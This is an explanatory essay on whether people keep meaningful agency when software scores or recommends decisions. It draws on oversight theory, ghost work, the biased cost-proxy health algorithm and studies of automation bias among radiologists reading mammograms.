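# Do people keep meaningful agency when machines help measure and decide?

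## What does it mean to keep agency in a decision a machine helps to make?

Engineering psychology, philosophy and law all study human agency in machine-assisted decisions. In these decisions, software measures, scores or recommends, and a person still reviews the result or decides, as now happens in hospitals, courts, welfare offices and many workplaces. The central question is whether that person's own judgement still determines the outcome, or whether the person only completes a process that would have run the same way without them. Writers use a dozen or so terms for this subject, some of them loosely, and the terms can all be illustrated with a single ordinary case.

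Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office opens a housing support claim from someone who has moved four times in a year. Before she reads the file, her screen shows a fraud-risk score of 82 out of 100 and a recommendation to stop payment and investigate. The score is a *machine measurement*, meaning a reading, score, count or category that a machine produces and a decision is then based on. Nothing is decided until she clicks, so she is a *human in the loop*, a person whose contribution the process needs before it can produce a decision. If payments stopped automatically at a score of 80 and she could only restore them, she would be a *human on the loop*, someone who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs without her. Her decision is an *override* if she departs from the recommendation, and it shows *automation bias* if she accepts the recommendation when the papers in front of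 her show that it is wrong.

Other terms describe how the caseworker and the software perform over many claims. The caseworker's *catch rate* is the share of the software's errors that she detects and corrects. *Human-AI synergy* is the amount by which she and the software together outperform the better of the two alone. *Deskilling* occurs if she leaves the reading of files to the software for some years and can no longer do it well. The claimant has *recourse* if she can learn of the decision, challenge it and have it changed. In a *participant arrangement*, people set the purpose and standards and supply judgements the result depends on. In a *helper arrangement*, the people who label, approve or handle exceptions have no say in the purpose, method or default result. The caseworker has *meaningful human agency* if her own judgement is informed, is free to differ from the machine's, and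 affects the outcome for reasons she could give.

### Four stages of one decision

The caseworker's click is the most visible part of her job, but it reveals little about her share in the decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. An older scale ranked automation along a single line of ten levels, with the person's role shrinking as the machine's grew. With four stages, a designer can consider how far to automate each one separately.

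In the benefits office, the software collects the tax, address and bank records, turns them into a score of 82, and fills in "stop and investigate" as the proposed result. The caseworker clicks to confirm it. She has full control of the last stage, carrying out the decision, but has lost the first three. In a different office, she might interview the claimant, work out what four moves in a year mean and decide on a result, after which the software would release or stop the payment and post the letter. The machine would control the last stage, but the decision would still be hers. Which stages a person keeps therefore matters a good deal. The early stages carry more weight because the later ones depend on them, and a caseworker can't consider a fact that the software never showed her.

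The loss is often less clear-cut than that, because a person can lose control of the analysis while still doing it herself. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Our caseworker may read the whole file properly, but she reads it after seeing the 82. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes how a high reoffending score can anchor a judge, who then selectively notices information that fits it.

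### Gates and switches

People have used "in the loop" to describe both workers who label training data and managers who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal role rather than their position. A person is in the loop, or a "gate", if the process cannot generate a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, or a "switch", if the process generates decisions by default but their intervention could prevent, modify or override the result. The practical test is whether the process would still produce decisions if the person were removed.

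Whether a person keeps agency depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and neither for the braking, at least in the moment. If the driver can adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand, though, Baum and Laux count that as an anticipatory way of being on the loop, distinct from watching in real time and from periodically reviewing logs, which can correct only future decisions. A benefits office's claim to have "a human in the loop" therefore means little until someone specifies which decision it covers.

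A gate is in a stronger position than a switch in one respect, because the process stops if a gate does nothing but continues if a switch does nothing. But a person is a gate as long as their contribution has to occur, whatever that contribution depends on. Suppose the caseworker handles 1,000 claims and confirms every recommendation without looking. No claim would get a decision if she were taken away, so she is a gate for all of them. Yet if she were replaced by a weight on the Confirm key, every claim would come out the same.

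Let *m* be the machine's recommendation, *e* the evidence in the file, and *h*(*m*, *e*) what the caseworker enters. Being a gate only requires her to enter something, but having agency requires that she be able to enter something different when *e* changes and *m* stays the same. If she is a rubber stamp, *h*(*m*, *e*) = *m* for every *e*. A colleague who read all 1,000 files carefully and agreed each time would leave the same record. The two differ in what they would have done with a different file, so agreement alone can't show whether a caseworker has agency.

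Baum and Laux reach the same conclusion about the person who must click "approve" and does so without judgement. They add that a well-prepared "switch", who watches from outside the decision chain, may protect people better than a perfunctory "gate", whose approval is required. This matters because some legal tests of human involvement depend on whether a person is present. But drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", Baum and Laux concede that a switch has to stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from doing the work, so it doesn't follow that caseworkers should move out of the chain and watch it instead. Giving one person both jobs doesn't help much either, because a caseworker who runs claims through the system all day is badly placed to judge it from a distance. Baum and Laux would rather have someone independent review the overall pattern.

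The anchoring that Sterz and her co-authors describe raises a further difficulty for Baum and Laux's account. Baum and Laux class a judge who consults a risk score as keeping a separate line of thought, because the judge could in principle reach the same view independently. But in practice, a caseworker who could have judged the four moves for herself may no longer do so once she has seen the 82. Baum and Laux do allow that the boundary is a matter of degree, and that long exposure to a model can gradually shape an analyst's intuitions.

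### What presence leaves out

The idea that people must do more than be present when a machine helps to decide began with weapons. The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal limits to weapons. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, credits the group with coining the term. The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that this promise rules out very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. It asked for control over each individual attack, with adequate information about the target and why it was proposed, a positive action by an operator to begin the attack, and accountability for the result. The phrase is now used for AI in general, though Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable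 AI*, find that it still has no universally accepted definition.

Sterz and colleagues give the most usable account for the person at the screen. They hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. Having a button doesn't guarantee it, because the button may be a "pseudo-option". For example, if another unit automatically reverses every claim the caseworker clears, she only seems to have a choice. An override that takes her twenty minutes of paperwork is still a real option, though an unattractive one.

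Epistemic access means that the caseworker knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what would happen if she stepped in. She needs to know that address changes raise the score, but she does not need to understand the software's code. Self-control means that she can choose any option open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion or monotony can prevent this. Having fitting intentions means that she wants to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that people who must report each override may let a doubtful output stand if they expect to have no good explanation for changing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on work design, adds that designers cannot rule out ill will but can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

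On this account, the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, and adding the fourth makes oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour. He has agency, along with power, knowledge and self-control, but he uses it badly. They judge oversight by how much it reduces risk, and by that standard a caseworker with poor judgement might do best to leave a sound score alone. Exercising agency therefore doesn't always lead to better results, and how often it does is a question for experiments. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough.

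Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start by treating people and machines as one system. They borrow from a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an act when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Their first condition for meaningful human control, *tracking*, requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human moral reasons and the facts those reasons concern. They illustrate failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results on its pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

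The fraud score can fail in the same way. It would be 82 whether the claimant had moved four times to hide income or to escape a violent partner. Only the first history gives a reason to stop her payment, so the score does not track that reason, even if it is right about most people who move often. A caseworker is also part of the system, so she restores the tracking when she reads the file and overrides the score in the second case, which is perhaps the clearest purpose of her judgement.

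Their second condition, *tracing*, requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes and still be responsible, because he chose to drink. A caseworker who never checked whether the system let her do her duty may likewise be responsible for a wrong decision she could no longer prevent. If the designers made that check impossible, they are responsible instead. If nobody is responsible, there is a "responsibility gap", which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as the situation that meaningful human control is supposed to avoid.

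### Whose agency?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires only that the reasons a system follows be human, and they accept that these may be the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. A payment system that faithfully applied the legislature's reasons could meet the condition even if the caseworker had no say. Meaningful human control over a system is therefore different from meaningful agency for the person operating it, and an argument about "the human" in a decision can go wrong by treating them as the same.

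Most discussions of agency focus on the *operator*, here the caseworker, but the *institution* can have agency too. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, including having goals, choosing, planning and learning from results, and they note that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. The benefits office is such a group. When it lowers the threshold for stopping payments from 80 to 70, many claims change outcome although no caseworker has judged any of them differently. Liu and Xu locate human agency in the power to set a system's goals and in final authority over crucial choices. In the benefits office, management sets the goals and the caseworker makes the final click. An institution can also lose its agency, for instance if it buys the score from a vendor and nobody on its staff can explain the threshold.

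The *person decided about*, here the claimant, knows why she moved but may never be asked. An appeal would give her something like the position of a switch, although it fits Baum and Laux's scheme awkwardly because it comes late, as a review of logs does, but concerns one particular decision. Her agency does not follow from the caseworker's. A conscientious caseworker can read the file, reject the score and decide for good reasons without ever hearing from the claimant. And a claimant can have real recourse against a payment stop that no caseworker saw, provided she learns of it in time and someone with the power to restore the money considers her reply.

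## How do human participants in AI systems differ from AI systems with human helpers?

People are participants in an AI system when they set the purpose and standards, and helpers when they work to a purpose and method that someone else has fixed. The same software can support either arrangement, depending on how an institution divides the work around it. In a helper arrangement, a manager, software designer or other person has usually fixed the purpose. "Helper" describes the position of the people inside the process, and the arrangement may suit its owners very well.

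Writers do not agree on these terms, and some reverse them. *The Human-in-the-Loop Fallacy* criticizes the popular phrase "human in the loop" for casting people as participants in an AI process when they should be its authors. In that essay, "participant" means the weaker role, which corresponds to a helper here.

The meaning of "human in the loop" also varies, so an organisation that promises one could mean any of several arrangements. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, notes that the phrase often refers to people who provide input to improve a model, and uses "algorithm-in-the-loop" for software that advises a person who makes the final decision. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) uses "human-in-the-loop" for cases where the person keeps primary authority. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews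 in Education* (2025) uses it for nearly the opposite, where the AI does most of the work and a person validates it.

### Who is in charge?

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, try to sort the cases by who controls the decision. They compare two systems. One recommends videos, and people correct it when it recommends something inappropriate. It considers their feedback, then decides what to show. The other assists a physician who is about to prescribe oral steroids for pain from a knee injury. Because the patient has diabetes, the software suggests that the physician reconsider. She may answer that the pain is acute and has to come first, or she may change the prescription because she hadn't known about the diabetes.

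A person and a machine exchange information in both systems, but the machine makes the decision in the video recommender, while the physician makes it in the medical system. Without the software, the physician would still examine the patient and prescribe something. Natarajan and colleagues call the medical system "AI-in-the-loop" and think people often mislabel such systems as human-in-the-loop. The mislabelling leads designers to run the wrong tests. Accuracy scores may be enough for the video recommender, but an accurate warning about steroids doesn't help the patient if the physician misreads it. Evaluators of the medical system should look at whether patients do better.

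The paper uses examples to make its argument and reports no experiment, but system designers have adopted the distinction. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026), for instance, describes planning software that its developers explicitly designed to keep the human expert as the primary actor.

However, "control" covers several powers, which are worth considering separately because one person may hold some without the others. In another of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, software grades assignments while the instructor sets the grading scheme and policies and reviews the uncertain cases. They class this as automation because the software leads on each assignment. Yet the instructor has decided what a good assignment is, which seems at least as important as marking any one of them.

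### Five tests for one pair of jobs

Suppose an editor is compiling a guide to seaside hotels. She stays in them, takes notes and has a drafting tool turn the notes into entries. At a booking website, the same tool drafts descriptions from the hotels' own listings, and a worker corrects 40 of them an hour. Any draft he leaves alone goes live after ten minutes. Both spend much of the day changing sentences a machine wrote.

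| Test | The editor | The corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the purpose? | She does: to help families with small children choose a hotel. | The website's managers do: to get more visitors to book. |
| Who defines a good result? | She does, and she can change her mind on reading a draft. | The managers do, with an error checklist and an hourly quota. |
| What happens if the person does nothing? | The guide has no entry. | The draft goes live as it stands. |
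| Can the person change the rules as well as the single case? | Yes. She can rewrite the tool's instructions or stop using it. | No. He can correct only the draft in front of him. |
| Is it the same process without the person? | No. The tool could still produce hotel text, but not her guide. | Yes. The same pages go out with more mistakes. |

Few people set a *purpose* alone. The editor's publisher wants the guide to sell, just as a caseworker in a benefits office works under a statute. The test is whether the editor can apply the purpose to the draft in front of her. If the tool leaves out an unfenced swimming pool, she can treat that as a serious failure because of who the guide is for. The corrector may notice the same omission, but if pools aren't on his checklist, he gets no credit for adding a sentence and has less time to meet his quota.

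So the *standard* depends partly on what the institution measures. If the website's managers count only drafts per hour and errors on the checklist, the corrector's view of what makes a description useful has no effect on what they treat as good work, even if they sincerely tell him to use his judgement.

The *default* test should ask what happens when the person makes the least effort the process allows, not only what happens when they do nothing. Suppose the website changed its software so that no draft went live without a click. If the corrector did nothing, nothing would be published, but a careless click would publish the same machine text as before. The editor's position has also weakened by this measure, because she once had to write at least something herself and could now paste in the draft.

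Changing the *rules* is different from influencing them. If the tool calls every small hotel "charming", the editor can forbid the word, but the corrector can only delete it from each new draft. The website might use his deletions to train the next version. That would give him some influence, but like viewers whose choices train a video recommender, he would decide nothing about the system. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that influence over an AI system has to stay close to the task the system supports, which would mean giving people like the corrector a way to change the instructions.

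The website's managers could let the corrector edit the tool's instructions without changing the tool, but a better model would not give him that power. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 documented incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. What users could know, see, stop and undo when something went wrong depended on how an organisation had deployed the agent, as well as on the model.

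The last test, *removing the person*, is whether the output would still be the same kind of thing without them. A process can require someone's action even if that person makes no difference to the kind of output. If the website required a click, a weight on the key could supply it, and the pages would serve the same purpose as before. The answer depends on how one describes the process, a difficulty that Baum and Laux also face with their driver and car. A manager could describe the corrector's process as "publishing accurate descriptions" and conclude that the corrector is essential to it. The removal test is therefore the easiest to manipulate and shouldn't decide a case by itself.

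The tests of who sets the purpose, standards and rules probably deserve the most weight, because whoever sets them can change the answers to the other tests. The editor could let the tool publish opening hours without her and take the job back next month. Similarly, the instructor with the grading software handles few assignments herself, but she participates in the grading because her scheme determines what the software looks for.

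### AI in the loop of humanity

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador, applies a similar contrast to whole societies. In *Democratization* (2026), Tang proposes taking citizens out of "the loop of AI" and putting AI into "the loop of humanity". Tang compares a human in the loop of AI to a hamster in a wheel, which gets plenty of exercise but does not steer.

The image comes partly from Tang's work as a consultant to Apple on Siri, its voice assistant, between 2010 and 2016. In an interview in July 2026, Tang recalled colleagues who cared a great deal whether a grandmother in Taipei could use the assistant. But if Siri failed to understand her accent, neither she nor anyone she knew could fix it. They could complain, but Apple might not respond. Tang contrasts this with free software, where users have the right to "fork" a program, meaning to copy it and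 develop their own version. If many people adopt the fork, its changes often end up in the original.

Of the five tests, Tang's complaint mainly concerns who can change the rules. It also extends the question to people who don't work on the product. The editor and the corrector do, but the grandmother only uses it, and a benefits claimant may not even have chosen to use it. Tang's testimony to the Canadian Senate, *A Good Enough Ancestor* (2026), asks that the people a system affects help set its rules before the system becomes infrastructure. It also asks that appeals lead to repair, which may mean correcting the one decision but may also mean changing the policy or retiring the system. An appeals office that restored one claimant's payment but left the scoring rule alone would only be correcting the one decision.

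*Democratization* makes the same point about countries. A government may buy powerful servers and still depend on a model, a development process and rules that people in Silicon Valley or Beijing control. Tang thinks such a country has gained terminals but not power. It supplies data and local labour for purposes that others set, roughly as the corrector does.

The corrector also has to keep up with the software, while the editor writes entries as fast as she can visit hotels. The five tests capture this difference in pace only through the corrector's quota. Tang observes that communities already have loops, such as raising children and passing on knowledge, and that an AI system placed within one can work at the community's speed.

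"The loop of humanity" leaves unclear whose purpose the AI should serve, since people want different things. When the interviewer raised this, Tang answered that each group could have its own system, tuned to its values and connected to the others. This makes disagreement between groups easier to handle, but it helps less when someone's own group outvotes or ignores her. She may be no more able to change a local system than the grandmother was to change Siri. One would have to apply the tests again inside each community.

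### The people behind automatic services

Some human helpers work out of sight. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes people whom companies pay by the task to do work that appears to be done by software. Over five years, the research team studied four platforms, conducted more than 200 interviews and collected tens of thousands of survey responses from workers in the United States and India.

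Gray and Suri open with an Uber driver, whom they call Sam, who has shaved off his beard. Uber's software compares his new selfie with the photograph on file, detects a mismatch and suspends his account. It then sends both pictures through CrowdFlower, a platform that distributes small tasks, to a woman in Hyderabad whom they call Ayesha. With a timer running in the corner of her screen, she looks at the eyes and the dimples, decides that both pictures show the same man and clicks "okay". Sam picks up his passenger, and neither he nor the passenger learns that Ayesha exists. Gray and Suri did not observe this scene but reconstructed it from time spent with such workers. They estimate that about 13,000 exchanges like it took place each day in the United States, or one in every 100 Uber pickups at the time.

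Ayesha has no say in the purpose or the rules. Uber decided that drivers must match their photographs, and a preset bar determines whether her answer is good enough. If her answer falls short or the timer runs out, she earns nothing, and she has no real way to complain. Still, she looks at the evidence, could answer either way, and so decides whether Sam works that day. She has more influence over her single case than a caseworker who approves every fraud score without reading it. A helper can therefore exercise real judgement, within limits that someone else has set.

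Ayesha's case also shows that the effect of "removing the person" depends on whether one worker is removed or all of them. If everyone who does her job stopped, Uber could not resolve its doubtful matches in this way, but if only Ayesha stopped, the platform could draw on tens of thousands of other people. Gray and Suri argue that the need for such workers persists because each advance in automation creates new tasks that software can't yet do, which they call the "paradox of automation's last mile".

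These workers' knowledge is often used only for the task itself. Justin, who labelled furniture pictures to train image software, had to look up what a "camelback couch" was. Kala, who checked phrases for adult content in Bangalore, asked her teenage sons what the slang meant, then clicked "no" and moved on to the next phrase. "They are more qualified to recognize these words than me," she told the researchers. If the system had treated her as a participant, someone might have used that remark to change who did the checking.

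### Sliding from one arrangement to the other

One objection is that the two arrangements are ends of a scale, and that an institution can move along it without changing any formal rules. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out such a scale, with the user of an AI agent as an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes three of these roles. An operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent when needed. An approver hears from the agent only when the agent meets an obstacle it can't resolve. An observer watches while the agent makes every decision.

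The editor could easily move down this scale. In her first year with the tool, she rewrites each draft from her notes. In the second, the publisher sees how quickly the drafts come and asks for three times as many hotels, so she stops visiting most of them and works from listings. By the third, she has become a corrector, checking drafts for errors under a deadline, though her contract has required her to "approve all entries" throughout.

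Many organisations expect to make some version of this move deliberately. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, almost everyone agreed that a human in the loop is the default for now, and many expected people to shift to supervising from outside. One interviewee from the energy industry spoke of building confidence in a system and then seeing how to "incrementally release the human". *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes a technical way to do this, using a system that records people's responses to an agent's proposals. Repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that the agent can safely take them alone, while frequent overrides may call for tighter limits.

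That inference is weaker than it looks, because nobody can tell from a record of approvals, including the caseworker's, whether anyone read what they approved. If the editor approves 300 drafts in a row because she is exhausted, a system of this kind could treat her approvals as a reason to stop asking her. Reviewers' inattention would then strengthen the apparent case for removing them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for the approver's role.

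Baum and Laux reply that some steps on such scales are changes in kind rather than degree. Their example is from the older ten-level scale of automation, where the computer at level five acts if the person approves, and at level six acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. An outsider can find this change in the software's settings, and a law can forbid it. The interview study includes a defence project where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, so the person cannot be moved to a supervisory position however capable the system becomes.

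This answers only part of the objection. The editor's decline happened entirely at level five, with her approval necessary at every stage, so neither the settings nor a law of that kind would have revealed it. In practice, the distinction between participant and helper does seem to be one of degree, with a few abrupt changes. An institution that wants to know which role its staff have has to apply the tests to the work as they currently do it, including how long they have for each case, rather than to the job description.

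Moving along the scale need not be a loss, either. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", specifications that let a coding agent work without step-by-step prompting. Of these, 36 per cent included human approval, mostly before actions that were destructive, financial or external, or that involved a live system. The designers of those loops had given up approving each step but kept approval where a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

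### When a helper is enough

The second objection is that helper is sometimes the right role for a person. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, points out that the phrase "humans in the loop" assumes people make better decisions than AI, which isn't always true. If software spots misspelt street names better than the editor does, she gains nothing by insisting on her own judgement about them.

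Natarajan and colleagues accept much of this. They think automation works best in well-defined contexts, and that people are most needed where the problem hasn't been defined and perhaps can't be. Software can lead in checking whether two drugs interact, which is reasonably well understood, but the physician should lead in general diagnosis, which is less so. They add that the two kinds of problem are usually nested, as when the drug check is part of the diagnosis. A physician can therefore be a helper in the check and a participant in the treatment.

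Data extraction for research reviews has the same structure. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* recommends that software first extract the data from each study, giving its source and jumping to the relevant passage, and that a researcher then validate every data point. The evidence that this saves time is slight because it comes from pilot work and anecdotal feedback. The researchers lose little agency by only confirming figures, provided they chose the question and decided which figures would answer it.

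Nesting also shows the limit of the objection, because greater accuracy can justify giving a machine a task within a standard but not the choice of the standard. We can call a machine "more accurate" only once we have decided what counts as correct. That is easy for street names but harder for a hotel description. The website's software may be excellent at predicting which wording brings in bookings and still be useless to a parent worried about the pool, and we can't use an accuracy score to decide whether the description should bring in bookings or inform the parent.

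The person doing a task and the person it affects may also have very different stakes in it. If Ayesha gets a photograph wrong, she may lose a few rupees, while Sam may lose his livelihood. Her small stake might justify giving her a narrow role, but it doesn't justify leaving Sam with no way to find out why his account is suspended and respond. Gray and Suri regard on-demand work as neither good nor bad in itself, and many of their interviewees hoped it would let them choose their hours and stay near their families. But even if the job suits Ayesha, the arrangement may still be unfair to Sam.

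Tang gives a reason to prefer participation that doesn't depend on accuracy. Tang told the interviewer that letting a digital double deliberate in its owner's place is like sending it to the gym with the owner's membership card, because the double gets stronger while the owner loses muscles and friends. Even if the doubles reached the same conclusion, their owners would have missed the practice of reaching it together. This argument has force for a town deciding how to regulate taxis or an editor learning what makes a good hotel, but very little for the spelling of street names.

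## When a machine does the measuring, how much is left for the person to decide?

By the time a person sees a machine's measurement, other people have usually made several choices that limit what is left to decide. Before the caseworker sees the fraud score of 82, someone has chosen what to measure as a stand-in for fraud, software has computed the score, someone has set the threshold for stopping payments, and someone has designed the screen that displays the result. The caseworker may have had no part in any of these steps, and each could affect her decision.

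### From fraud to a number on a screen

No database records fraud itself, so developers train software to predict something that a database does record, which they call the *label*. The benefits office might use past claims that its investigators marked as fraudulent. But investigators mark only the claims they look into, so the score partly predicts whom they tend to suspect. The managers who order the software and the developers who build it could choose a different label. To choose well, they would need to know how the records were made and which claimants the records misrepresent. Claimants may know this best, and *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends developing predictive algorithms with the people they are likely to affect.

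The software then *computes* the score. A data scientist or outside auditor with access to both scores and outcomes could find faults here by comparing them across many claims. If the caseworker's screen lists the records behind the score of 82, she may catch a smaller kind of fault, such as a clerical duplicate among the four moves.

Setting the *threshold* involves a judgement about whom to burden, even though it looks technical. Stopping payments at a score of 80 instead of 90 catches more fraud but also cuts off more honest claimants. Managers or legislators could move the threshold, and they would need to know how many honest people score above it and what a month without housing support does to them. The caseworker can't count those people because she sees one claim at a time. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Union's highest court held that a score can itself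 be a decision, because a threshold can leave so little for the next person to decide.

Finally, a designer chooses how to *display* the result. The caseworker might see the 82, the words "high risk" or a list of reasons, either before or after she opens the file. The designer would need to know how people interpret these displays. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that an output of 87 does not mean an 87 per cent chance of cancer, though a tired reader could easily take it that way. The caseworker has more influence over this step than over the other three, since she may be able to read the file before the score.

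### When spending stood for sickness

The best-documented case of a badly chosen label comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan studied commercial software that picked patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers used such tools on about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Unusually for outsiders, they could also see the software's inputs, scores and label.

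The hospital wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It worked from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it gave their doctors some background information and asked them to consider enrolment.

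Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, and some Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust doctors. Low spending therefore often meant that a patient had gone without care, and the software gave that patient a low score.

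To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a programme that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients identified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new predictors on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

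| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three predictors worked reasonably well, and a manager could have defended any of the labels. Yet the choice of label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. The software's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the method the same, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

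Doctors could correct some of this, because the hospital asked for their judgement on everyone above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled as many patients from each band of scores as it did, but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have raised it to 26.9 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the doctors redressed a small part of the bias, though this may overstate their effect.

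A more careful doctor would probably have enrolled more sick patients, but she still could not have seen the fault. Suppose she reviews a Black patient at the 60th percentile. The claims data are correct, and the patient will probably cost little next year. The fault appears only when someone compares the health of many Black and White patients with equal scores. An auditor who compared costs instead would have found almost nothing wrong. Among the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, much as the software had predicted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment. Knowing this would have given a doctor reason to doubt every low score, but no way to tell which were wrong. The hospital also never asked her about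 patients below the 55th percentile.

### Reading an image beside a suggested answer

Radiologists are better placed than those doctors, because the evidence for the measurement is on their screen. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists use that evidence. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a BI-RADS category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

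When the machine's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 per cent among the inexperienced, 24.8 per cent among the moderately experienced and 45.5 per cent among the very experienced. The radiologists could see the whole image and were free to disagree with the suggestion.

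The drop may not be the same size in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. A real product that was wrong in 12 out of 40 cases would probably lose its users' trust. Moreover, Dratsch and colleagues compared images that had right suggestions with images that had wrong ones, rather than the same images with and without a suggestion.

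A British experiment comes closer to practice on both counts. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers detected a median of 71 per cent of these cancers unaided, but only 39 per cent with the tool.

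The tool's false alarms had no such effect. Readers correctly cleared 21 per cent of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked when they worked alone, and 39 per cent when they used the tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool marked three areas, scoring them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on that image unaided, but only two did so with the tool. The low scores may have reassured them. A mark also gives the reader a particular place to examine, whereas the tool displayed nothing for areas that scored below 10, so a cancer it missed looked the same as healthy tissue. Whoever chose that cutoff partly decided where the readers would look.

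Eye-tracking data support this explanation, but only weakly. The readers' gaze settled 0.44 times a second on the missed cancers with the tool and 0.47 times without it, a small change compared with the fall in detection. The study was a pilot, and AI misses were far more common in its test set than they would be in ordinary screening.

Experience seems to protect readers from false alarms better than from false reassurance. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than very experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of brain scans, found the same difference. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced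 readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference is in general.

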